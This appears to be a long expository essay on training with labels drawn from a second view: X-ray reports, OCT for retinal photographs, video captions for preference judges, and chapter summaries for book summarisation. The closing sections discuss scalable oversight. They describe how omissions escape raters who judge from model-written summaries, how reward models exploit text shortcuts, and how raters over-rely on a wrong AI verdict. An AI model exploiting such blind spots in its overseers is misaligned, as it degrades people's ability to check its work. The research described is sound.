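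Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In each range below, the lower figure counts every "uncertain" report label as a disagreement, and the higher figure counts it as an agreement.

| Condition | Kappa | Positive on image only | Positive in report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (tubes, wires) | 0.74 | 53 | 13 |
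| Pleural effusion | 0.51 to 0.61 | 11 | 65 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.34 to 0.49 | 26 | 49 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormal white area) | 0.40 to 0.41 | 100 | 50 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.29 to 0.34 | 101 | 15 |
| No finding | 0.29 | 38 | 40 |
| Atelectasis | −0.01 to 0.46 | 75 | 31 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (wide central shadow) | −0.05 to 0.10 | 223 | 5 |

A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found several causes. The disagreement in the worst row probably came from the instructions. The report reader had to mark only the most specific condition, so when a report described an enlarged heart, the reader left "enlarged cardiomediastinum" blank, while the image readers marked both. This rule also affected lung opacity. Radiologists did omit cardiomegaly from reports, especially in intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays and radiologists may mention the heart only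 when it changes. Some omissions came from using only the Impression, since radiologists had sometimes described the condition in the longer "Findings" section.

The opposite is true of effusion and edema, which the reports mark positive more often than the image readers do, because the radiologists who wrote the reports had seen the patient's earlier X-rays. They described a "trace residual" effusion where readers with only the current image saw too little to call positive. Mistakes and differing thresholds explain some of the remaining disagreement.

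The image labels are not a perfect reference either. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labeled 650 images and, separately, the matching reports. For four common conditions, agreement between the radiologists (kappa) was 0.80 to 0.94 on the reports but only 0.15 to 0.67 on the images. The contrast was sharpest for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly about which reports described it (0.94), but the report labels hardly matched the agreed image labels (about 0.22). Radiologists often need clinical information, such as whether the patient has an infection, to tell consolidation from other white areas.

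Across 12 conditions, 59 per cent of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40 per cent of the positive report labels were negative on the images. The choice of labels also changed how the models ranked. For atelectasis, the top model against report labels ranked ninth against image labels. Fytas and colleagues don't recommend one kind of label for every purpose. Image labels test what a model can detect in the X-ray, while report labels test how well it agrees with a doctor who had more information.

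### Predicting image labels from the text

Jain and colleagues tried to close the gap by training a language network to predict from a report what radiologists would see in the image. They had too few radiologists' image labels for this, so they used an image model's outputs instead. They ran the image model, which had been trained on CheXpert's report labels, on the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, and trained the language network to predict its outputs from the Impressions alone. A simple regression then converted the network's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each condition. They fitted this regression to the radiologists' image labels, leaving out each study when testing on it.

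They scored the result, VisualCheXbert, by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct. It averaged 0.68 over the eight conditions, compared with 0.54 for CheXpert's own software. It also matched the image labels more closely than the radiologist who had read the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 depending on how one counts the uncertain labels.

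Most of the gain doesn't require the image model. When Jain and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to the old software's output, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.65. The regression can learn, for example, that a report of an enlarged heart makes a positive image label for enlarged cardiomediastinum far more likely, which corrects for the difference in instructions. The score for that condition improved by 0.53. Without it, VisualCheXbert's average gain over the software is about 0.08, and edema, effusion and support devices showed no clear gain.

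The regression also reflects a hospital's reporting habits. It predicted that support devices were less likely when a report mentioned atelectasis, presumably because radiologists seldom mention atelectasis in intensive care, where most of the devices are. A hospital with different habits would need a new regression. Jain and colleagues suggested that their labels could train better image models, but they did not test this.

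### Language models as report readers

Large language models have since made the extraction of labels from reports more accurate, with a smaller benefit for the image models trained on those labels. Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets*, used one to extract each finding along with its location, its severity and the radiologist's degree of certainty. They also added a category, "Stable", for comparisons with an earlier report that don't show whether the condition is present. The labels' F1 score was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of competing software. An image model trained on the richer labels improved by 1.1 points in AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. This second gain is modest, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

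Many tests of such labellers cannot show whether the gap has closed. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, for example, Abdullah and Kim (2025) scored a fine-tuned language model on 687 reports labelled by radiologists. A perfect score would mean that the model labels reports as well as a radiologist does. But in Jain and colleagues' study, a radiologist's labels from reports often disagreed with the image.

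*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) provides a more direct test using knee scans, comparing Claude Opus 4.5's reading of MRI reports with expert labels for 58 knees. The AUROC was 0.996 for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which radiologists nearly always mention, and 0.820 for fluid in the joint. The experts found fluid in 35 knees. According to the model's reading, the reports described fluid in 18 of those, ruled it out in 13 and did not mention it in four. More accurate reading can't recover the four omissions, and it could help with the 13 only if the model had misread those reports.

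An image model trained on those report labels did better on joint fluid, at 0.957. The scan mostly doesn't show why a radiologist left fluid out of a report, so the image model could not learn to copy each omission. RF-Pose avoided some of its camera teacher's false alarms in the same way. Over all 12 findings, the report labels and the image model scored about the same (0.892 and 0.896), and an equal mixture of the two scored 0.927. But when Kooklan trained a new image model on the mixture, it scored 0.872 on a hidden test, against 0.877 for one trained on the report labels alone. With 58 knees and a single training run per fold, this evidence is exploratory, but so far training on the better labels hasn't improved the image model.

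Language models can help by separating findings that a report doesn't mention from findings it rules out. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, used one to rewrite each report sentence about a CT scan as findings marked present, absent or uncertain. In training, they ignored uncertain findings and gave unmentioned ones 0.3 times the weight of those marked absent. This raised AUROC on chest scans by about 4 points compared with training on whole sentences. More than half of the gain came from the marking, because without it the words "no effusion" teach the image model that an effusion is present. At an outside hospital the model scored 82.8 out of 100, higher than all earlier models, but the labels for that test also came from reports.

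### Correcting for what radiologists leave out

How much harm omissions do depends on whether they are random. Suppose that radiologists mention a condition with the same probability c whenever it is present, whatever the X-ray looks like. A model that counts blanks as negatives then learns

score(image) = c × probability that the condition is present.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists review CheXpert images. At least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32 cases, but the original reports had not mentioned it in 14 of these. That makes c about 0.56, so even an unmistakably enlarged heart would score only about 0.56. The scores would still rank the images correctly, and dividing them by c would restore the probabilities. But if radiologists omit the condition more often in intensive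 care, the model can recognise those X-rays by their tubes and learn to score them lower, which dividing by a constant doesn't correct.

Kobayashi and colleagues developed a correction for findings omitted at random and used it to train models that write reports. When they deleted up to 30 per cent of the mentions at random, the corrected model still found 76 to 77 per cent of true cases, while the uncorrected one found fewer as the deletions increased. On real reports, the correction appeared to recover more omitted findings overall, though the sample was small. It did not help with cardiomegaly, the condition omitted most often. The cardiomegaly cases mentioned in reports looked measurably different from those omitted, so the omissions were not random.

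### Diagnosing swelling from an eye photograph

A label made from another view can also be better than any label people can make from the learner's view. Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, which threatens sight. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan, measures the swelling directly but is too expensive for most screening programmes. They photograph the retina instead, and graders look for hard exudates, yellowish deposits that often accompany swelling. Exudates are a poor guide to swelling. In one earlier study, only 42 per cent of patients with exudates had swelling on OCT, and in another, a third of eyes with swelling had no such signs.

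Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, trained a model on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. They labelled a photograph positive if an OCT scan of the same eye showed a central thickness of at least 250 micrometres, but the model never received the scan itself. They then compared the model with three retinal specialists on 1,033 new photographs, again using OCT as the reference.

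| | Sensitivity (swollen eyes found) | Specificity (other eyes cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 80% |
| Three specialists | 82 to 85% | 45 to 50% |

About 27 per cent of these eyes were swollen. Among 1,000 such photographs, the model would wrongly identify swelling in about 146 and the specialists in between 364 and 400. The model and the specialists would miss about the same number of swollen eyes.

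The photographs therefore contain information about thickness that specialists using the exudate rule were missing. Specialists labelling the photographs would have passed the rule's errors on to the model, whereas OCT labels let it find whatever visible signs go with real swelling. The OCT labels also avoid the main faults of X-ray reports, because every eye had a measurement and nobody had to decide whether the swelling was worth mentioning. The study doesn't rule out that people could learn the same signs by practising with OCT results as feedback.

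Varadarajan and colleagues trained new models on photographs with everything blacked out except a circle, to find which part of the image held the information. A circle around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, was enough for an AUROC above 0.85 when its radius equalled the width of the optic disc. This was close to the 0.89 for the whole photograph. Circles centred on the optic disc had to be much larger to exceed 0.8. The model was therefore relying mainly on the region where the swelling occurs, though the researchers could not say which features it used there.

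The model's advantage over human graders was smaller on 990 photographs from the United States, where the camera, scanner and definition of swelling were all different. Specificity was 91 per cent for the model and 79 per cent for the graders, but the model found only 57 per cent of the swollen eyes and the graders found 55 per cent.

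## Captions in place of video

In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained a video model named LLaVA-Hound using scores from a judge that did not see the videos. Another model captioned each video, and the judge used the caption to score LLaVA-Hound's answers about the video.

The captions were meant to save money. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted images, cost $30 per million tokens, and each video requires several images. ChatGPT cost $1.50 per million tokens to process text, so scoring all the answers cost less than $20. An earlier project paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences.

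### From ten frames to a preference

The method has four steps.

1. GPT-4V receives ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos and writes a detailed caption.
2. ChatGPT reads 80,000 of these captions and writes three questions with answers for each. A video model with seven billion parameters trains first on the captions and then on the 240,000 questions and answers.
3. The video model watches the videos for 20,000 of the questions and gives six answers to each. ChatGPT receives the question, the reference answer, the caption and one of the six answers. It writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5.
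4. For each question, the researchers pick at random one answer that scored at least 3 and one that scored less. They drop questions whose answers all fall on the same side, which leaves about 17,000 pairs.

The video model then trains on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))]).

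Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer after receiving the video and the question, π₀ is the same probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The caption doesn't appear in the formula and affects training only through the choice of the preferred answer.

ChatGPT also wrote the questions from the captions, so the caption normally contains the fact a question asks about. Problems are more likely when an answer adds details beyond that fact.

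### A true detail marked as an invention

Suppose a one-minute video shows a woman making pancakes, and GPT-4V receives one frame every six seconds. A cat jumps onto the counter and the woman lifts it down, which takes two seconds. An event that short has a two-in-three chance of falling between frames. In this case it does, so the caption doesn't mention the cat. ChatGPT writes the question "What does the woman do after pouring the batter?" and the reference answer "She flips the pancake with a spatula."

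The video model's own frames happen to include the cat. It gives two answers, "She lifts a cat off the counter, then flips the pancake with a spatula" and "She flips the pancake." The judge is told to check whether an answer matches the reference without adding inaccuracies. Because the caption gives no evidence of a cat, the judge scores the first answer 2 and the second 4. Training then makes the first answer less likely, although it is equally true and more complete.

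An answer with an invented cat would have received the same 2, because the judge cannot tell the two apart. The caption can also cause the opposite mistake. If GPT-4V mistook the spatula for a knife, an answer that mentioned a knife would score well.

One such pair among 17,000 does little harm, but captions made from ten frames will tend to omit the same kinds of thing, such as brief events and background objects. If the judge regularly marks down answers that mention them, the model learns to leave them out even when its own frames show them.

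### Agreement with a judge that saw the frames

To check the caption-based scores, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V score answers from the video frames. They took 200 videos from each of three collections, with one question and two answers per video, one that ChatGPT had preferred and one it had rejected. GPT-4V scored both answers for 490 of the 600 videos. The correlation between ChatGPT's and GPT-4V's scores was 0.47, so each set accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. Leaving out ties, the two models preferred the same answer in more than 70 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If that rate held for the training pairs, GPT-4V would have preferred the rejected answer in up to about 5,000 of them.

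It is hard to tell from these figures how good the caption-based judge is. GPT-4V had written the captions, so anything it misread in the frames could mislead both judges, which favours agreement. But ChatGPT had a reference answer and GPT-4V did not, although its instructions were to compare the answer with one. That difference favours disagreement.

GPT-4V also gave higher average scores than ChatGPT, 3.5 against 2.9. This would be expected if ChatGPT counted uncaptioned details as mistakes, but the reference answer could also have made ChatGPT stricter, or GPT-4V may have been lenient towards a model trained on its own captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the overall scores of each model's captions,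 all twelve favoured their own captions, and some also favoured those from related models. Human viewers would have been a better check on ChatGPT than GPT-4V was.

### Gains on independent answers and on caption-based ones

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Hound on three existing sets of questions about short videos, MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA. The datasets supplied the correct answers, which did not depend on GPT-4V's captions. Preference training raised average accuracy from 62.65 to 70.75 per cent. ChatGPT still judged whether an answer matched the dataset's, and the final model's accuracy ranged from 70.75 to 82.03 per cent across three versions of ChatGPT. The gain from preference training varied less, from 7.2 to 9.9 points.

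They also used captions to write new questions about the same videos, and had ChatGPT score the answers against those captions, counting a score of at least 3 as correct. ChatGPT had also chosen the training pairs, using the same cut-off. The table gives average accuracy over the three sets of videos. LLaVA-Hound was built from Video-LLaVA.

| Test | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-Hound before preference training | LLaVA-Hound after |
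|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, the datasets' own answers | 59.7 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| New questions, caption-based judge | 34.4 | 63.6 | 72.0 |

Preference training added about eight points on both tests, so the model did not just learn to score well with the judge used in its training. The earlier stages of training put LLaVA-Hound 3 points ahead of Video-LLaVA on the independent answers but 29 points ahead on the caption-based ones. Zhang and colleagues credit the training on 900,000 captions, and long answers may well reveal improvements that one-word answers hide. But a model trained on GPT-4V's captions also learns which details such captions mention, and the caption-based test rewards mentioning those details.

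On the new MSVD questions, the share of answers with a caption-based score of at least 3 rose by 6.7 percentage points, but the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. Scores are whole numbers, so lifting 6.7 per cent of answers over the cut-off should add at least 0.067 to the average, and some other answers must therefore have lost marks. The training pairs used the same cut-off, which may have taught the model to reach a 3 more often without teaching it to reach a 5.

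Most of the independent answers are a single word, so they can't show whether the model invents fewer details. If the answer is "pancake", a model that says so is marked correct even if it also mentions a cat that isn't in the video.

Later users of such data may also lose track of who made the judgments. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a reward model on 3,000 items from ShareGPTVideo, the dataset behind LLaVA-Hound, and described the dataset as containing human preference data. However, the preferences used to train LLaVA-Hound came from ChatGPT.

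### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model that receives the image may still not use it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three collections of preferences between answers to questions about images. They removed the images from training, testing or both. The figures are the percentages of new pairs from the same collection that the models ranked correctly.

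| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with images | with images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| text only | text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| text only | with images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| with images | text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A model that never received images did almost as well as one that always did. The last row shows that models trained with images kept most of their performance when tested without them.

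POVID shows how this can happen. Its rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted, many of them irrelevant to the question. A reward model can therefore learn, without using the image, to mark down answers with irrelevant details. LLaVA-Hound's pairs would offer a similar shortcut if its judge often marked answers down for including details that the caption lacks. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets to remove the effect of answer length, the text-only models remained highly accurate, so the shortcuts go beyond a preference for long or short answers.

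Such shortcuts stop working when the answers come from a different collection. When Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the other two collections, average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 per cent. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on its own collection but 47.8 per cent on one of the others. They then split each unfamiliar test set into pairs a text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some of that difference may arise because certain pairs are hard for any model, but its size suggests that both models relied on much the same text patterns.

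The correction trains a text-only twin alongside the main model and uses the twin's mistakes to decide which examples matter. If L is the main model's loss on an example and Lₜ is the twin's, the example's weight is

w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).

Suppose the main model gives the right choice a probability of 0.7. If the twin gives it 0.95, the text is enough to decide the case, and the weight is 0.13. If the twin gives it 0.2, the weight is 0.82. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the text misleads. The twin is not needed after training.

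Reweighting the training examples raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent and lowered it on familiar ones by 1.2 points. It also helped when the reward models had to pick the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, the answering model scored 43.4 without any selection. The ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V picked answers that scored 39.9, worse than no selection, while the reweighted one reached 44.5. The gains for the other two collections on this test were about one point or less. Reweighting can only emphasise examples that a collection already contains, and in POVID nearly every answer can be worked out from the text alone.

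### Judges that watch the video

By 2025, judges that accept video had become common. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with Qwen3 language models that judged from written descriptions of the videos. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest of the video judges, wrote the descriptions. One test used long videos and measured how often a judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one.

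| Judge | Input | Correct answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | description | 67% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | description | 64% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | description | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | video | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | video | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | video | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | video | 71% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that video input is crucial, and the results for the two large video judges support this. But small judges did better with a large model's description than with the video itself, so a good description can make up for a judge's weak vision. On a second test, which compared judges' scores with intended ratings for short answers, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters that read descriptions reached a correlation of 0.78, close to the largest video judge's 0.80.

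It also affects whether captions save compute. As Waheed and colleagues point out, the total should include the compute used to produce a detailed description, and here that required the 72-billion-parameter model that could have judged the video directly. The extra compute is easier to justify when one description is used for many judgments, as in LLaVA-Hound, where each question had six answers to score.

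Learning to judge text or still images did not reliably prepare models to judge video. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,100 pairs of long answers. Flex-Judge, trained on text preferences, scored 37.3 per cent, and two judges trained on image preferences scored 47.9 and 49.8. Coin flips would score about 36 per cent rather than 50, because each judge decided every pair eight times, with the order varied, and a four-four split counted as a failure. Flex-Judge was therefore close to guessing, but the other two had some skill. A third image-trained model reached 58.9, but it scored each answer separately, so split votes could not lower its score.

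The best result, 63.8 per cent, came from a model that Wei and colleagues trained on 35,000 video preferences and 210,000 image preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 62.9 per cent. Wei and colleagues made each video preference by pairing a correct and an incorrect response to a question with a known answer. No judge had to rely on a caption, but the method works only for questions whose answers are already known.

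### Which frames the judge receives

A judge given video still receives only some of the frames, and the choice of frames matters a great deal for long recordings. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) is a test built from seven collections, each with about 100 hours of online video. Every question requires evidence from two places in a collection. A model wrote a correct answer and four versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. The judge compares two of these answers and must pick the better one.

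Each of the 17 judges received 128 frames, with the sound or a transcript from the same parts of the recording. In one condition, the frames were evenly spaced, about one every 47 minutes. In the other, a search system ranked 30-second pieces by similarity to the question and took two frames from each of the top 64.

| Judge | Evenly spaced frames | Retrieved frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 71.0% | 75.4% |
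| Qwen-3.8-Max | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 49.2% | 59.7% |

Human raters agreed with the intended choice on 93.0 per cent of a sample of 152 pairs, but their task was easier because Islam and Song gave them the relevant moments and marked the differences between the answers. A fairer comparison limits the model judges to the two relevant segments, about an hour of video. This raised Qwen-3.7-Flash from 67.5 to 73.6 per cent and Gemma from 59.7 to 62.9 per cent, still far below the human raters.

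Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. In 61 per cent of cases, the search had missed the deciding evidence. In another 15 per cent, it had found the right half-minute, but neither of the two frames showed the deciding moment. The judges misread a frame they had received in only 6 per cent of cases, so more detailed images and longer reasoning made little difference.

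One of these cases closely resembles the cat on the counter. An on-screen label identified a fish as a spiny dogfish, but none of the 128 frames contained the label. All four judges relied on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage, and chose the wrong answer. The instructions also told judges to treat anything the frames did not show as unsupported. The rule is a reasonable guard against invention, but it penalises true details that the selected frames miss, just as a caption-based judge penalises true details that the caption omits.

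The scores with evenly spaced frames are surprisingly high. A frame every 47 minutes will seldom show either deciding moment, yet Gemini-3.7-Flash was right 71 per cent of the time. The wording of the answers probably contains clues to which is better. Islam and Song discarded a set of answers only if two text-only models both ranked all five versions correctly, so weaker clues could remain. For example, the longer answer was better in only 41.7 per cent of pairs, so a judge could beat chance by favouring the shorter one. The test therefore measures the effect of better frames more reliably than it measures a judge's understanding.

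### Captions as a guide to the image

A caption can still help a judge that receives the image, by pointing to things worth checking. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train a captioning model. Its judge compares each new caption with a reference caption and notes omissions and contradictions. It counts an omission only if the image supports the missing fact, and a contradiction only if the image shows that the new caption is wrong, so a mistake in the reference should not decide the score.

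They trained the model with different evidence available to the judge and averaged the results on two tests of caption quality.

| Judge's evidence during training | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| Reference caption only | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Both | 81.5 | 73.3 |

Training with the image alone gave almost no benefit, while training with the reference caption alone gave most of it. So captions had an advantage beyond efficiency here, even though the judge could see the images. Lu and colleagues explain that without a reference the judge can only form an overall impression. The study used still images, and a stronger judge might find the important details without a reference. The full method agreed with human rankings of two captions 61.1 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but still means frequent disagreement.

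This method would not penalise the true cat, because the reference caption doesn't contradict it. An invented cat would escape for the same reason. Lu and colleagues calculate how often errors go undetected if they fall at random among the facts in a scene. With N facts, of which the reference mentions m, the chance that k errors all escape is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with k factors.

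If a caption covers 10 of the 20 facts in a video, a single error goes undetected half the time, and three errors all go undetected about one time in ten. These figures assume that the caption covers a random sample of the facts, but real captions tend to cover large objects and main events, much as radiologists tend to report findings that affect treatment. A model could therefore invent background details with little risk of being caught, and repeated training would not correct the habit.

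## Summaries in place of books and long records

Replacing a video with a caption saves money, but an overseer has less choice about replacing a novel with a summary. People OpenAI paid to read whole books took more than 12 hours per book on average, and another hour to write a summary. Training can require tens of thousands of human judgments, and nobody can collect that many at 13 hours each.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided, because checking takes too long or needs expertise they lack. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher describes the aim as making human supervision improve along with the models. One approach is to have AI help with the checking. The overseer then judges partly from text a model wrote, and can miss whatever the model left out.

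### Summarising a book in steps

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents book summaries as a test of such methods. The full account is by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used versions of GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Their software cut each book into passages, where possible at chapter or paragraph breaks. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. For a typical book this took four steps:

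| Step | Text to be summarised | Summaries per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 600 tokens of the book | about 200 | 128 tokens |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from step 1 | about 20 | 192 tokens |
| 3 | up to 8 summaries from step 2 | about 3 | 384 tokens |
| 4 | the summaries from step 3 | 1 | 384 tokens |

The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same step as would fit, to give it some context on the story so far. It received nothing from later in the book.

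Raters first wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and their choices were used to train a reward model, much as in the 2017 robot experiments. At every step, raters judged a summary only against the text the model had received. At step 4, they read at most about 1,150 tokens instead of a book of about 120,000. A set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes.

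The rater and the learner therefore saw almost the same material, unlike the rater and the agent in the installation tasks, and from step 2 onwards neither had the book itself. In the early rounds, raters worked through consecutive passages, so they knew slightly more of the book than the learner did.

### How an omitted fact disappears

In chapter 2 of a detective novel, a housekeeper might reset a stopped clock. In chapter 30 the detective proves that she set it wrong, which destroys the murderer's alibi.

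All three raters judge correctly on the text they have. At step 1, a rater compares two summaries of the passage from chapter 2, only one of which mentions the clock. The rater hasn't read chapter 30 and has instructions to penalise small details included without good reason, so picks the summary without the clock. At step 2, another rater reads a dozen summaries that don't mention a clock, and so can't mark the model down for leaving it out. The rater at step 4 may learn that the alibi depended on a clock, but can't find out who reset it or when.

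Further training would not correct the omission, because Wu and colleagues treated each summary as a separate task with its own reward. A bad final summary did not lower the reward for the step-1 summary that caused the problem.

False statements can pass from one step's summaries to the next in the same way. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater at step 2 who reads about a proposal has good reason to prefer a summary that includes it. An omission leaves no statement to trace, but someone who doubts the proposal can trace it back through the steps to the original passage, which Wu and colleagues count as an advantage of the method.

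The losses also multiply. If each step kept an important fact 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure), 24 per cent of such facts would remain after all four. Some themes may be lost at the first step. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

They would have liked raters to judge each summary against the book itself, with the lower-level summaries as an aid. They chose the simpler design mainly because their models could not take in enough text. Raters with access to the book could have looked up anything confusing or contradictory, but they would have been less likely to look up the clock, because a summary without it reads well.

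### Ratings from people who had read the book

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average its summaries were far worse than the human ones.

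The whole-book ratings were also much lower than the ratings at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one step to the next. People who know the whole book may also be stricter, but they are the only raters who could notice that something important was missing.

The model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with Obama winning the presidency in 2008. It leaves out his childhood, marriage and earlier career, which the best human summary covers. Someone reading only the model's summary would see no sign that the memoir covers anything before the election.

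They also measured the loss without human raters, by giving the summaries to a question-answering model and scoring how closely its answers matched reference answers about the book or film. The score was 21.0 with the summaries from one step below the top and 18.5 with the final summary alone, so the last step had removed information needed to answer the questions.

More supervision at the higher steps did not help. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first step-2 summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on every step. One possible reason is that the summaries raters had to read got worse at the higher steps, and raters agreed with one another less when those summaries were incoherent.

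### Checking long summaries for errors

Researchers call a summary faithful if the source supports every statement in it. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) measured this for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with GPT-4 checking each sentence of a summary against the source. On Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the scores ranged from 78.9 to 86.8 per cent and did not fall steadily as the texts grew. The longest of these texts is about a fifteenth the length of a typical book in the OpenAI project, and stronger models may well do better, so the scores are a poor guide to how faithfully a current model would summarise a novel.

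*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses novels. Its judge compares each sentence of a summary with an excerpt and looks for four kinds of error: information that is not in the text, a wrong name or number, a wrong relationship, and a sentence that contradicts the text entirely. All four concern what the summary states, so a summary that left out the clock would pass. Because the judge must also accept reasonable inferences from the excerpt, the marriage proposal could pass too if the excerpt did not include the dance.

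*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites doubts about whether other researchers could reproduce the results of human checks on long summaries, since a book allows many good summaries and takes so long to check. The review also finds that studies disagree about how well language models judge faithfulness. Some report performance comparable to human judgment, while others find no statistically significant relationship with it.

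### Showing raters the evidence or the model's conclusion

A model can also help a rater by finding and quoting the relevant parts of the source. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared this kind of help with fuller kinds in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences.

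The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority.

On its own, the assistant was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for an individual rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of raters. The researchers therefore asked whether a weaker assistant could still help people on these sentences.

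They divided raters into ten groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main risk was over-reliance, where raters do worse than they would alone because the assistant is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. The table gives the raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

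| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% |

Jain and colleagues report the drop as regression coefficients, and the two approximate figures are conversions of those. A coefficient of −0.77 for reasoning and verdicts means the odds of a correct answer fell by more than half.

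Quotations raised raters' overall accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent. When reasoning and verdicts were added, accuracy was 69.8 per cent, not clearly better than with no help, because large losses on some sentences mostly cancelled large gains on others. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce their over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts.

A verdict shown with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without verdicts caused statistically significant over-reliance, but at least one of the forms without a significant effect had a coefficient of −0.34, close to the −0.36 for a verdict with a confidence score. Search results alone did not cause over-reliance or improve accuracy, and neither did a debate format that set two opposing outputs side by side.

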